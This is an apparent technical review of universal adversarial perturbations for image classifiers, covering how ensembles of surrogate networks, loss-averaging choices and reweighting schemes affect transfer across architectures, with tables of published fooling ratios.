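# Universal adversarial perturbations made with ensembles of neural networks: how architectural diversity affects attack strength

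## Universal perturbations and transfer between networks

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier change its answer when added to almost any image. Most adversarial attacks are image-specific, meaning the attacker computes a new pattern for each image. A UAP is harder to find because the same pattern has to work on very different images, but once attackers have one, they only need to add it to each new image. Researchers study UAPs as a security risk and to learn how neural networks divide up the space of possible images.

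Computing a UAP normally requires full access to a network's inner workings. An attacker without that access can compute the pattern on a surrogate model, a network open to inspection, and hope that it also works on the target model, the network under test. A network that was not used to compute the pattern is a held-out target, and transfer is the pattern's success on such a network. Papers use these terms differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call the target the "victim model", while Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use "target model" for the network on which the attacker computes the pattern.

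Transfer often fails when the surrogate and target networks differ in design. The usual remedy is an ensemble attack, which computes one perturbation using several surrogates together. The attacker must choose how to combine the surrogates and how much they should differ.

### Logits, losses and the gradient step

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

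The loss measures how bad the network's answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attacker chooses these changes using the input gradient, which has one entry for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

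Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap way to use it. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The changes to the pixels then all push the loss in the same direction. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other change of at most ε per pixel would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why imperceptible changes suffice. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays fixed. If all 150,528 weights have size 0.01 and each pixel value moves by one grey level, 1/255 of its range, the score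 shifts by about 5.9. Moving each value up or down at random by the same amount would typically shift the score by about 0.015.

It is less clear whether real networks fail for this reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly by tracing exactly where a network's output stops being linear between an image and its adversarial version. The two lay in different linear regions, and the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more non-linearity than a random direction did. So the gradient-sign method works, but the linear explanation for it is at best incomplete.

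Many small steps, with a fresh gradient at each, fool the surrogate more often than one large step, but they can transfer less well to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed image-specific perturbations on Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google. One step fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images, and ten small steps fooled it on all of them. On its held-out successor, Inception v4, the single step succeeded on 28.2% of images and the ten-step attack on only 22.8%. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the repeated steps exploit quirks of the surrogate that other networks lack. Adding momentum, a running total of earlier gradients that steadies the direction, raised the ten-step attack's success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%.

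### Network families, depth and width

An architecture family is a set of networks that share a basic design and differ mainly in depth and width. Depth is the number of layers with trainable weights. Width is the number of channels in a layer, or the number of filters the layer applies to its input.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced the VGG networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. These networks stack convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Almost all the filters are 3 by 3 pixels. The networks have between 11 and 19 weight layers, and their width starts at 64 channels and doubles in stages to 512. VGG-19 has three more weight layers than VGG-16.

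Stacking more layers eventually makes a network worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, so that each block has to learn only a correction. Its ResNets have up to 152 layers. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea with DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it, so a stack of L layers has L(L+1)/2 connections instead of L.

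ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a convolutional network with larger filters and other design choices borrowed from transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of using a stack of sliding filters. It then uses attention, which weighs how much each patch should contribute to every other, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer. MLP-Mixer also starts from patches, but instead of attention or ordinary convolutions, it alternates small fully connected networks that mix information between patches with others that mix it between channels.

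### One pattern for many images

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to image x, and v for the pattern. In its most common form the definition of a UAP has two conditions:

- |vᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i
- P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, where x is a random natural image

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give the budget in units of 1/255. With a budget of 10/255, or 3.9% of the range, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130. Dong and colleagues allowed 16/255, or 6.3%.

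The second condition sets how often the pattern must change the network's label. With δ = 0.2, it must do so on at least 80% of images. The share of images whose label changes is the fooling ratio. It does not depend on the correct label, unlike the attack success rate, which is the share of images labeled incorrectly. For example, if a network is right on 75% of clean images, a blank pattern has a fooling ratio of zero but an attack success rate of 25%. Many experimenters therefore count success only among images that the network first classified correctly.

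Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published 2017) that such patterns exist for the leading networks of the day. Their algorithm starts from a blank pattern and works through 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, ten for each of 1,000 classes. If the current pattern already changes the network's label for a photograph, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the photograph with the pattern added across the nearest decision boundary, adds this change to the pattern, and trims the pattern back to the budget. It repeats its passes through the photographs until the pattern fools the network on a large enough share of them.

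At a budget of 10, the patterns fooled the networks they were computed for on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images, none of which were used in the computation. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of images. Each network has more than one effective pattern, since reshuffling the training images produced patterns nearly at right angles to one another.

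Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest step to the decision boundary for each of many images and found that these steps concentrate in a small number of directions. A random perturbation built from the 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with about 10% for a random perturbation of equal length in any direction and about 85% for the UAP itself. This explains why one perturbation works on many images within one network. A second network need not have the same weak directions, so they tested transfer between networks separately.

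### The first cross-network table

They took the pattern made for each of six networks, added it to the same validation images, and tested the other five networks on the results. GoogLeNet, the ancestor of the Inception networks, has 22 layers and runs filters of several sizes in parallel. CaffeNet and VGG-F are close variants of AlexNet, the eight-layer network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012. In the table below, each row is the network the pattern was made for, each column is the network tested, and the entries are fooling ratios in percent.

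| Pattern from | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 93.3 | 74.0 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | 93.7 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 78.9 |

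Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues highlighted VGG-19, whose pattern fooled every other network tested on more than 53% of images. VGG-16's pattern did slightly better, fooling each of the other networks on at least 55.8% of images. The team called the patterns "doubly universal" because they worked across both images and networks.

The table also shows that patterns transfer better between networks with similar designs. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, the fooling rate was only four or five points lower than on the network the pattern was made for. Between VGG-F and CaffeNet, the rates were 71.8% and 74.0%. VGG-F is named after the Oxford group that built it, but its design is much closer to CaffeNet's than to VGG-16's, so these two also count as similar. The other 26 off-diagonal entries average 49%, and the highest is 64.0%, below all four entries for the similar pairs.

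Distance between designs cannot be the whole story, though, since distance is the same in both directions and transfer is not. The VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, while the ResNet-152 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 47.0%. It would be natural to conclude that VGG networks make better surrogates. But that conclusion did not survive a repetition. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, printed fresh results for the same method at the same budget:

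| Pattern from → tested on | First report | 2023 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 → VGG-16 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| VGG-19 → GoogLeNet | 53.6 | 35.2 |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 58.0 | 28.5 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 63.4 | 29.4 |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 47.0 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-19 | 45.5 | 60.5 |

In the rerun, success on the network used to compute the perturbation matches the original result to a tenth of a point. Transfer from VGG-19 to ResNet-152 has halved, however, and ResNet-152 is now the better surrogate, where VGG-19 was before. The two teams may have used different trained copies of the same architectures, which would be enough to change these figures considerably. Transfer within a family held up much better, and the gap between transfer to the other VGG network and transfer to less closely related networks is wider in the rerun. So the family effect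 looks solid, but any single cross-family figure from these tables deserves little weight. Chaubey and colleagues were therefore too generous to the original method when they wrote in their survey of the "excellent transferability" of UAPs.

### Universal over images or over models

The word "universal" causes some confusion because it can mean that a perturbation works across images or across models. A UAP that makes VGG-19 misclassify nearly all photographs but has little effect on ResNet-152 is universal only over images, while an image-specific perturbation that fools ten different networks is universal only over models. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses "universality" in the second sense, for perturbations that depend on the input. Its perturbations from one ResNet cut the accuracy of four held-out ResNets by 39 to 56 percentage points, but transfer to other architectures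 was much weaker.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested perturbations that are universal over images on four systems that plan a car's path from camera images. One perturbation was computed for each system, added to every frame, and then tried unchanged on the other three systems. Of the twelve combinations, those within one family showed partial transfer and those across distinct families showed almost none.

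Most of the literature on transfer concerns image-specific perturbations, and its results need care when applied to UAPs. One early result seems to contradict the family effect. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that perturbations from one ResNet did not always transfer better to another ResNet than perturbations from VGG-16 did. ResNet-50 still classified 17% of the VGG-16 examples correctly, against 18% of those from ResNet-152 and 21% of those from ResNet-101. With 100 test images, these gaps amount to between one and four images. The perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 grey levels, more than twice the maximum that a budget of 10 allows for any pixel. A family effect is hard to detect when nearly all perturbations transfer.

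Their geometric result is more relevant to ensembles. For most images, the input gradients of different networks, including different ResNets, were almost at right angles. But when they plotted the region each network classified correctly around one example photograph, the boundaries for all five networks lined up well. The networks therefore share weaknesses, even though one network's gradient is a poor guide to another's.

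### Three ways to combine surrogates

Suppose that an attacker has K surrogates. Surrogate k produces logits zₖ and gives the correct class y the probability pₖ. The weights wₖ add up to one, and are usually all 1/K. The attacker can take the average at three different points in the calculation, and then raises the resulting loss:

- Averaging probabilities: loss = −log( Σₖ wₖ pₖ )
- Averaging logits: loss = −log( softmax( Σₖ wₖ zₖ ) at class y )
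- Averaging losses: loss = Σₖ wₖ · ( −log pₖ )

Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced the first, and Dong and colleagues added the other two. For a UAP, the attacker averages the chosen loss on x + v over many images x, using the same v for every image.

The three formulas are identical with a single surrogate but can differ greatly with two. Suppose two networks, whose only classes are cat and dog, are given a photograph of a cat with the pattern added. Network A has logits of 4 for cat and 0 for dog, so it gives cat a probability of 0.98. Network B has logits of 0 for cat and 2 for dog, so it gives cat a probability of 0.12, which means the pattern has already fooled it. The last two columns below show how fast the combined loss rises as each network's cat logit falls relative to its dog logit, which measures how strongly that network influences the next step.

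| What the attacker averages | Combined loss | Pull of A | Pull of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| Logits | 0.31 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Losses | 1.07 | 0.009 | 0.440 |

When the losses are averaged, 98% of the gradient comes from B, which is already fooled, because cross-entropy is steep where the correct class has a low probability and nearly flat where it has a high one. Averaging probabilities reduces B's share to 86%, and averaging logits removes the imbalance. The same problem arises between images. One badly misclassified photograph can outweigh the rest, so Liu, Zhong and colleagues cap the cross-entropy of each image.

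Equal pull on the logits does not give each network equal influence on the pixels, because the pixel gradient also depends on how sharply each network's logits respond to the image. Four perpendicular gradients of equal length have a sum that points 60 degrees from each of them, so a step in that direction still raises every surrogate's loss. If one gradient is ten times as long as the others, the sum points in almost the same direction as that gradient and the other networks have little influence, which is known as dominance. A sign vote avoids this by counting only the sign of each surrogate's gradient at each pixel.

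Dong and colleagues compared averaging logits, probabilities and losses, using image-specific perturbations at a budget of 16 on 1,000 images. They held out each of four networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) in turn and attacked the other three. Averaging logits gave the best result on the held-out network in all twelve comparisons. With momentum, success rates on a held-out Inception v3 were 87.9% for logits, 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses. The best single surrogate reached 69.8% on the same target, so the choice of formula mattered less than using an ensemble. ResNet-152, the only network without Inception modules, was the hardest to fool when held out, at 69.6%.

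Liu, Zhong and colleagues made UAPs by averaging the losses of AlexNet and VGG-16 at a budget of 10. They ran six variants of their optimiser on this pair and on VGG-16 alone, so the results show the effect of adding AlexNet. It raised the fooling ratio against GoogLeNet in every variant, by between 9 and 18 points, and against ResNet-152 by 2 to 6 points. Against VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16, it lowered the fooling ratio in five of the six variants, by 3 to 5 points. A plausible reason is that the budget is fixed, so pixel changes that work against AlexNet displace others that work against VGG networks. Although this is only one pair of surrogates, it shows that adding a network can strengthen a UAP against one target and weaken it against another.

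## Training on several networks at once, and the dominance of one

Larger ensembles have the same trade-off between targets. Even when the networks are weighted equally, the perturbation can end up attacking only one of them.

### A generator trained on four networks

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a neural network to generate universal patterns instead of optimising one pattern directly. Their generator turns ten random numbers into a full-size pattern within a budget of 10, and new random numbers give a new pattern. During training they added the patterns to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ran the results through a fixed classifier, and adjusted the generator to lower a loss with two parts. The first part rewards fooling the classifier. It is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the classifier gives its original label for the clean photograph after the pattern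 is added. The second part rewards differences between the outputs that two patterns produce on the same photograph, which discourages the generator from producing only one pattern.

A generator can be trained to attack several classifiers at once by adding up their losses. One generator trained this way on VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 produced patterns with a mean fooling ratio of 76.4% on three held-out networks, CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Generators trained on a single network reached 71.3% (VGG-16), 61.9% (ResNet-50), 60.6% (VGG-F) and 60.2% (GoogLeNet).

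This is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar designs than it looks, because each held-out network had a close relative in the ensemble. CaffeNet had VGG-F, VGG-19 had VGG-16, and ResNet-152 had ResNet-50. Mopuri and colleagues also tested generators trained on each relative alone. The VGG-F generator fooled CaffeNet on 81.3% of images, the VGG-16 generator fooled VGG-19 on 73.3%, and the ResNet-50 generator fooled ResNet-152 on 66.4%, an average of about 74%. An attacker who knew the target's family could therefore have come within three points of the ensemble by using a single related network, so the ensemble helped mostly by removing the need to know the family.

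The single-network figures are also uncertain. The VGG-16 generator averages 71.3% in the ensemble comparison, but in the paper's main transfer table it scores 65.6%, 73.3% and 54.4% on the same three networks, an average of 64.4%. The two figures may come from different training runs. The ensemble beat its best member by 5 points if the first figure is right, or by 12 if the second is.

A generator trained on all seven networks fooled them on 80.1% of images on average, compared with 88.0% for seven generators each trained on and used against a single network. The fooling rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower on every network because all seven shared one budget.

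No single network dominated in this experiment, and the form of the NAG loss is a likely reason. The slope of −log(1 − q) with respect to the logit of class c is q, so a network's influence fades once the pattern fools it. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, 89% of the gradient would come from network A, which the pattern has yet to fool, whereas averaging cross-entropy losses gave 98% of it to network B.

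### Finding the dominant network

Weng, Luo and colleagues used a more common loss in *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2023) and encountered a problem. Their surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They computed patterns from 50,000 ImageNet training images at a budget of 10, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They held out eight networks: VGG-11, VGG-13, a VGG-19 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers), ResNet-18, ResNet-101, WideResNet-50-2 (a ResNet-50 with wider blocks), DenseNet-161 and GoogLeNet. Their baseline takes the equally weighted average of the three surrogates' logits, which they call the fused logits, and raises its cross-entropy.

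To see how much each surrogate contributed, they borrowed a tool from Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. It treats a network's logits for all 1,000 classes as one long list and compares two such lists, a and b, by their Pearson correlation:

r = cov(a, b) / (σₐ · σ_b)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if the lists rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

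Zhang, Benz and colleagues added photographs together in 1,000 random pairs and gave the sums to VGG-19. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, it was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with those of the sum. When they added a UAP to a photograph, the logits of the sum correlated more strongly with those of the UAP than with those of the photograph. The opposite was true for image-specific perturbations. They concluded that a UAP contains features of its own and that images act like noise on top of it. It therefore makes sense to feed a UAP to a network on its own, without a photograph.

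For their ensemble's pattern, Weng and colleagues found that the fused logits correlated with VGG-16's at 1.00, with ResNet-50's at 0.76 and with DenseNet-121's at 0.69. Apart from scale, the fused logits were practically the same as VGG-16's. VGG-16's logits were much larger than the others, with an axis that runs to 400 in the scatter plots, while the axes for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 stop at 25 and 30. The average of the three is therefore mostly VGG-16's logits divided by three.

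The correlation of 1.00 does not prove that the other two networks had no influence on the pattern, because a sum always correlates well with its largest part. But the fooling ratios also suggest that VGG-16 dominated. The pattern fooled VGG-16 on 95.8% of images, ResNet-50 on 74.7% and DenseNet-121 on 68.4%.

VGG-16 can still dominate when the logits are weighted equally if its logits respond most sharply to the pixels. Cross-entropy does not limit this dominance, because once the fused prediction is wrong, each further unit by which the wrong class leads adds about one unit of loss, however large the lead already is. Averaging the losses instead made things slightly worse, with fooling ratios of 95.9%, 68.6% and 61.7% on the three surrogates. This fits the bias of loss averaging towards networks that the pattern already fools.

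Adding VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 with equal weights gained almost nothing against ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, judging by a comparison with patterns computed on ResNet-50 alone. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a survey with its own experiments, reports results for such patterns, computed with the same type of loss and the same budget as the ensemble's but with 20,000 training images. They fooled ResNet-18 on 63.2% of images and GoogLeNet on 48.1%, compared with 60.0% and 50.3% for the ensemble of three.

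### Splitting the divergence

An obvious remedy is to add a penalty whenever a surrogate's prediction strays from the fused one. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Write Fᵢ for the fused probability of class i and Sᵢ for one surrogate's:

KL = Σᵢ Fᵢ · log( Fᵢ / Sᵢ )

Weng and colleagues tried this penalty, which kept the three networks' highest logits close for the first 100 to 125 iterations, but then VGG-16's rose sharply again. To explain the failure, they used an algebraic split from *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022), a paper on training one network to imitate another.

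Let t be the class towards which the attack pushes the image. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses t. In an ordinary attack, t is whichever class currently has the highest fused logit on the perturbed image. For every other class, let F̂ᵢ = Fᵢ / (1 − Fₜ), which is that class's share of the probability left over after t. These shares add up to one, and Ŝᵢ is the same quantity for the surrogate. Substituting Fᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · F̂ᵢ, and likewise for Sᵢ, splits each logarithm in two, and collecting the terms gives:

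KL = [ Fₜ · log( Fₜ / Sₜ ) + (1 − Fₜ) · log( (1 − Fₜ) / (1 − Sₜ) ) ] + (1 − Fₜ) · Σ_{i≠t} F̂ᵢ · log( F̂ᵢ / Ŝᵢ )

The part in square brackets depends only on the probability each side gives to t. The sum at the end compares how the two sides spread the remaining probability over the other 999 classes. That sum is multiplied by 1 − Fₜ, which a successful attack drives towards 0.

Suppose the fused prediction divides the remainder 80 to 20 between two classes, while the surrogate divides it 20 to 80. The sum is then 0.83, a large disagreement. It adds 0.42 to the penalty when Fₜ = 0.5, but only 0.008 when Fₜ = 0.99 and 0.0008 when Fₜ = 0.999. A lead of seven logits over all the other classes combined is enough for 0.999, and VGG-16's logits ran into the hundreds. So the better the attack works, the less the penalty depends on the other classes. The part in brackets remains, but Weng and colleagues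 point out that it has much the same effect as the attack loss, because it also raises the logit of class t.

Their solution was to delete class t from both lists of logits before applying the softmax, and to penalise only the disagreement over the other classes:

non-target loss = Σₖ Σ_{i≠t} F̂ᵢ · log( F̂ᵢ / Ŝₖᵢ )

The loss no longer includes the factor 1 − Fₜ, so the penalty stays equally strong throughout the attack. It also keeps the networks' logits on a similar scale. The softmax depends on the differences between logits, so a network whose logits differ by hundreds cannot produce the same probabilities as one whose logits differ by tens. With this loss and the reweighting described next, the correlation between the fused logits and each surrogate's logits was 0.93, and the axes of all three scatter plots ended at 50 or 60.

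### Weights that follow the hardest network

The reweighting comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*. Let Lₖ be an attack loss on surrogate k that falls as the attack succeeds. The attacker looks for the pattern that minimises the following quantity, while the weights move to maximise it:

Σₖ wₖ · Lₖ − (γ/2) · Σₖ (wₖ − 1/K)²

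The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Without the second term, the maximum would put all the weight on the network that is currently hardest to fool, which makes the optimisation unstable. With a very large γ, the weights stay equal. The algorithm alternates between updating the pattern and updating the weights, one step each.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with image-specific perturbations of handwritten digits on four small classifiers. With equal weights, the perturbations fooled two of the classifiers on at least 98.9% of images and the other two on only 59% and 65%, and 48% of the perturbed images fooled all four. Min-max weights raised the two low figures to 93% and 94%, lowered the two high ones by less than one percentage point on average, and raised the share of images that fooled all four to 90%. The weight of one hard classifier rose to 0.45, then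 settled at 0.3 as the attack on it began to work.

That is a very small loss for the gain, but the perturbation budget was a fifth of the full brightness range, or about 51/255. The loss was larger when they applied the same scheme to images instead of networks. For groups of ten small colour photographs that had to share one pattern on VGG-16, min-max weights raised the share of groups in which every image fooled the network from 22.4% to 30.8%, but lowered the share of individual images that fooled it from 85.9% to 79.1%.

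### The price of balance

The table below gives Weng and colleagues' fooling ratios, in percent, for non-targeted attacks. The min-max column shows results for attacks that reweight the surrogates' losses, and the equal-weights column shows results for attacks that average their logits.

| Tested on | Equal weights | Min-max weights only | Non-target loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (surrogate) | 95.77 | 86.76 | 90.89 | 91.17 |
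| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 74.67 | 87.60 | 89.02 | 89.41 |
| DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | 68.38 | 84.76 | 85.55 | 86.25 |
| VGG-11 | 77.25 | 72.54 | 76.22 | 77.98 |
| VGG-13 | 89.62 | 82.10 | 85.54 | 86.21 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 89.07 | 84.82 | 88.05 | 89.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 59.98 | 69.36 | 73.19 | 74.04 |
| ResNet-101 | 53.87 | 70.38 | 72.57 | 73.91 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 64.09 | 75.39 | 77.61 | 78.66 |
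| DenseNet-161 | 57.80 | 70.48 | 73.21 | 74.65 |
| GoogLeNet | 50.33 | 54.78 | 61.04 | 61.83 |
| Mean of the eight held-out networks | 67.75 | 72.48 | 75.93 | 77.04 |

With both changes, the held-out mean rose by 9.3 points. Nearly all of the gain came from outside the VGG family, with ResNet-101 up by 20 points. Within the family, VGG-16 lost 4.6 points and VGG-13 lost 3.4, while VGG-11 and VGG-19 hardly changed. These results would be expected if the equal-weight pattern was close to a pure VGG attack and balancing shifted part of its budget to other architectures. Gaining 15 points on ResNet-50 and 18 on DenseNet-121 was worth losing fewer than five on VGG-16. The unbalanced ensemble is still the better choice against a target that resembles VGG-13.

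Most of the improvement comes from the non-target loss. It raised the held-out mean by 8.2 points on its own, and min-max weights added another 1.1. The original KL penalty reached only 70.79%, with VGG-16 still at 95.3%. Min-max weights helped more without the non-target loss, raising loss averaging from 65.1% to 72.5%.

Weng and colleagues present both changes as cures for dominance, but the table suggests that the non-target loss also improves transfer in another way. Min-max weights alone gave the most even results, with all three surrogates within three points of one another. The non-target loss alone left a gap of more than five points between VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, yet its patterns transferred 3.5 points better. Balancing the surrogates is therefore not enough for good transfer. Perhaps matching the outputs on 999 classes steers the pattern towards features that all three networks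 share, but the experiments do not test this.

Targeted attacks, which aim to move every image into one chosen class, transferred much less well. Averaged over eight target classes, equal weights on the logits moved 14.3% of images into the chosen class on held-out networks, and the full method moved 26.8%. On GoogLeNet the figures were 1.9% and 8.6%. Dong and colleagues had found that averaging logits worked better than averaging losses for image-specific attacks, but here averaging losses moved 20.7% of images into the chosen class, compared with 14.3% for averaging logits.

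For two targets, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, a better loss on one well-chosen surrogate worked about as well as a balanced ensemble of three, so there is reason to be careful about crediting the ensemble with all this. In their survey, Weng and colleagues also tried a loss that lowers the cosine similarity between a network's logits for an image with and without the pattern. A UAP computed with this loss on ResNet-50 alone fooled ResNet-18 on 77.1% of images and GoogLeNet on 57.5%, compared with 74.0% and 61.8% for the balanced ensemble. Neither paper combines the cosine loss with a balanced ensemble, so it is unclear how far the two gains would add up.

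Weng and colleagues also tested their patterns on defended networks, but report the results only as bar charts. The defences were AugMix (training on blends of altered copies of each image), training on images with artificially changed textures, adversarial training (training on perturbed images), and a purifier network that cleans images before classification. The equal-weight ensemble beat single surrogates against the three training-based defences, but barely against the purifier. The non-target loss clearly raised the fooling ratio, and min-max weights raised it slightly more. The methods ranked in the same order on undefended networks. Adversarial training is a strong defence against UAPs. In the survey, optimised patterns from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training on only 10% to 13% of images.

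### Family, depth and width

In this small set of held-out networks, family appeared to matter more than depth or width. The balanced ensemble fooled ResNet-18 on 74.0% of images and ResNet-101 on 73.9%, despite their difference in depth (18 and 101 layers). The rate was 78.7% for WideResNet-50-2, which has the same depth as the surrogate ResNet-50 but wider blocks, and 74.7% for DenseNet-161, which is deeper and wider than DenseNet-121. GoogLeNet, the only held-out network without a relative among the surrogates, was by far the hardest to fool, at 61.8%.

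GoogLeNet may simply be harder to fool, though. The survey concludes this from patterns made on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and suggests building robust networks with GoogLeNet's Inception modules. Mopuri and colleagues' measurements are evidence against GoogLeNet being harder to fool. Their GoogLeNet generator fooled GoogLeNet itself on 90.4% of images, and their generators for the six other networks fooled it on 66.7% on average. The average transfer rates to ResNet-152 and VGG-16 were lower, at 56.9% and 57.9%.

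Weng and colleagues' table provides a better control because it shows the same targets before and after balancing. While VGG-16 dominated, GoogLeNet and ResNet-101, neither closely related to the VGG family, were about equally hard to fool, at 50.3% and 53.9%. Once balancing gave ResNet-50 a substantial influence on the pattern, the gap grew to 12 points. ResNet-50's similarity to ResNet-101 would explain the wider gap, which a fixed difference in robustness would not.

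The survey's figures show something similar for DenseNet-121, which has shortcut connections like a ResNet. Averaged over six losses, patterns optimised on VGG-19 fooled DenseNet-121 on 37.2% of images and GoogLeNet on 36.8%. Patterns optimised on ResNet-50 fooled them on 53.2% and 45.8%. However, some networks are easier to fool than others. The ResNet-50 patterns fooled VGG-16 on 67.0% of images, but ResNet-18, which is in the same family as ResNet-50, on only 62.1%. With only eight held-out networks, seven of them related to a surrogate, the survey cannot properly separate the effect of architectural similarity from differences in how easily each network is fooled. A later comparison of 69 networks is better suited to that.

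### Varying each surrogate's weights

An attacker can also get variety from a single architecture. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the surrogate while they compute the UAP. For each batch of images, they start from the original network and take ten small steps that adjust its weights to classify the clean images more confidently. They then take ten steps that alter the images, again to lower the loss. Finally, they update the UAP to raise the loss on the adjusted network and images. The limits on both kinds of change grow with each pass through the data, so the UAP is trained on easy cases before hard ones.

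The inner minimisation in "maximin" here runs over the network's parameters and the images. Unlike in min-max weighting, the weights of the surrogates in the ensemble stay fixed. For their ensemble test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues averaged the losses of AlexNet and VGG-16, the pair Liu, Zhong and colleagues had used. They compared their method with plain gradient training and with Liu, Zhong and colleagues' gradient aggregation, which collects gradients from many small batches before each update. All the fooling ratios below are for 10,000 training images and a budget of 10. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test the VGG-16 pattern on ResNet-50.

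| Tested on | Plain training, both surrogates | Gradient aggregation, both | Dynamic maximin, both | Dynamic maximin, VGG-16 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 71.0 | 82.4 | 91.4 | 49.4 |
| VGG-16 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 94.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 50.2 | 60.5 | 66.3 | 57.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 63.9 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 |

Plain training again left one surrogate, VGG-16, more than 25 points ahead of the other, AlexNet. The dynamic method cut the gap to under six points without any loss on VGG-16. A better optimiser can therefore improve results on the weaker surrogate without the loss that Weng and colleagues accepted for balance. The size of the improvement depends on the pair of networks, and these two experiments used different pairs.

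Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an average of 76.9% for their method and 74.2% for gradient aggregation, but these averages include the two surrogates. On the four held-out networks alone, they fall to 68.3% and 66.4%. Most of the difference comes from GoogLeNet, and the results for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are nearly equal. The method has a larger advantage when data are scarce. With 500 training images, it averaged 59.2% on the held-out networks, about what plain training achieved with 10,000. However, it is slow, taking 2 hours 21 minutes to make a pattern for VGG-16, compared with 28 minutes for plain training.

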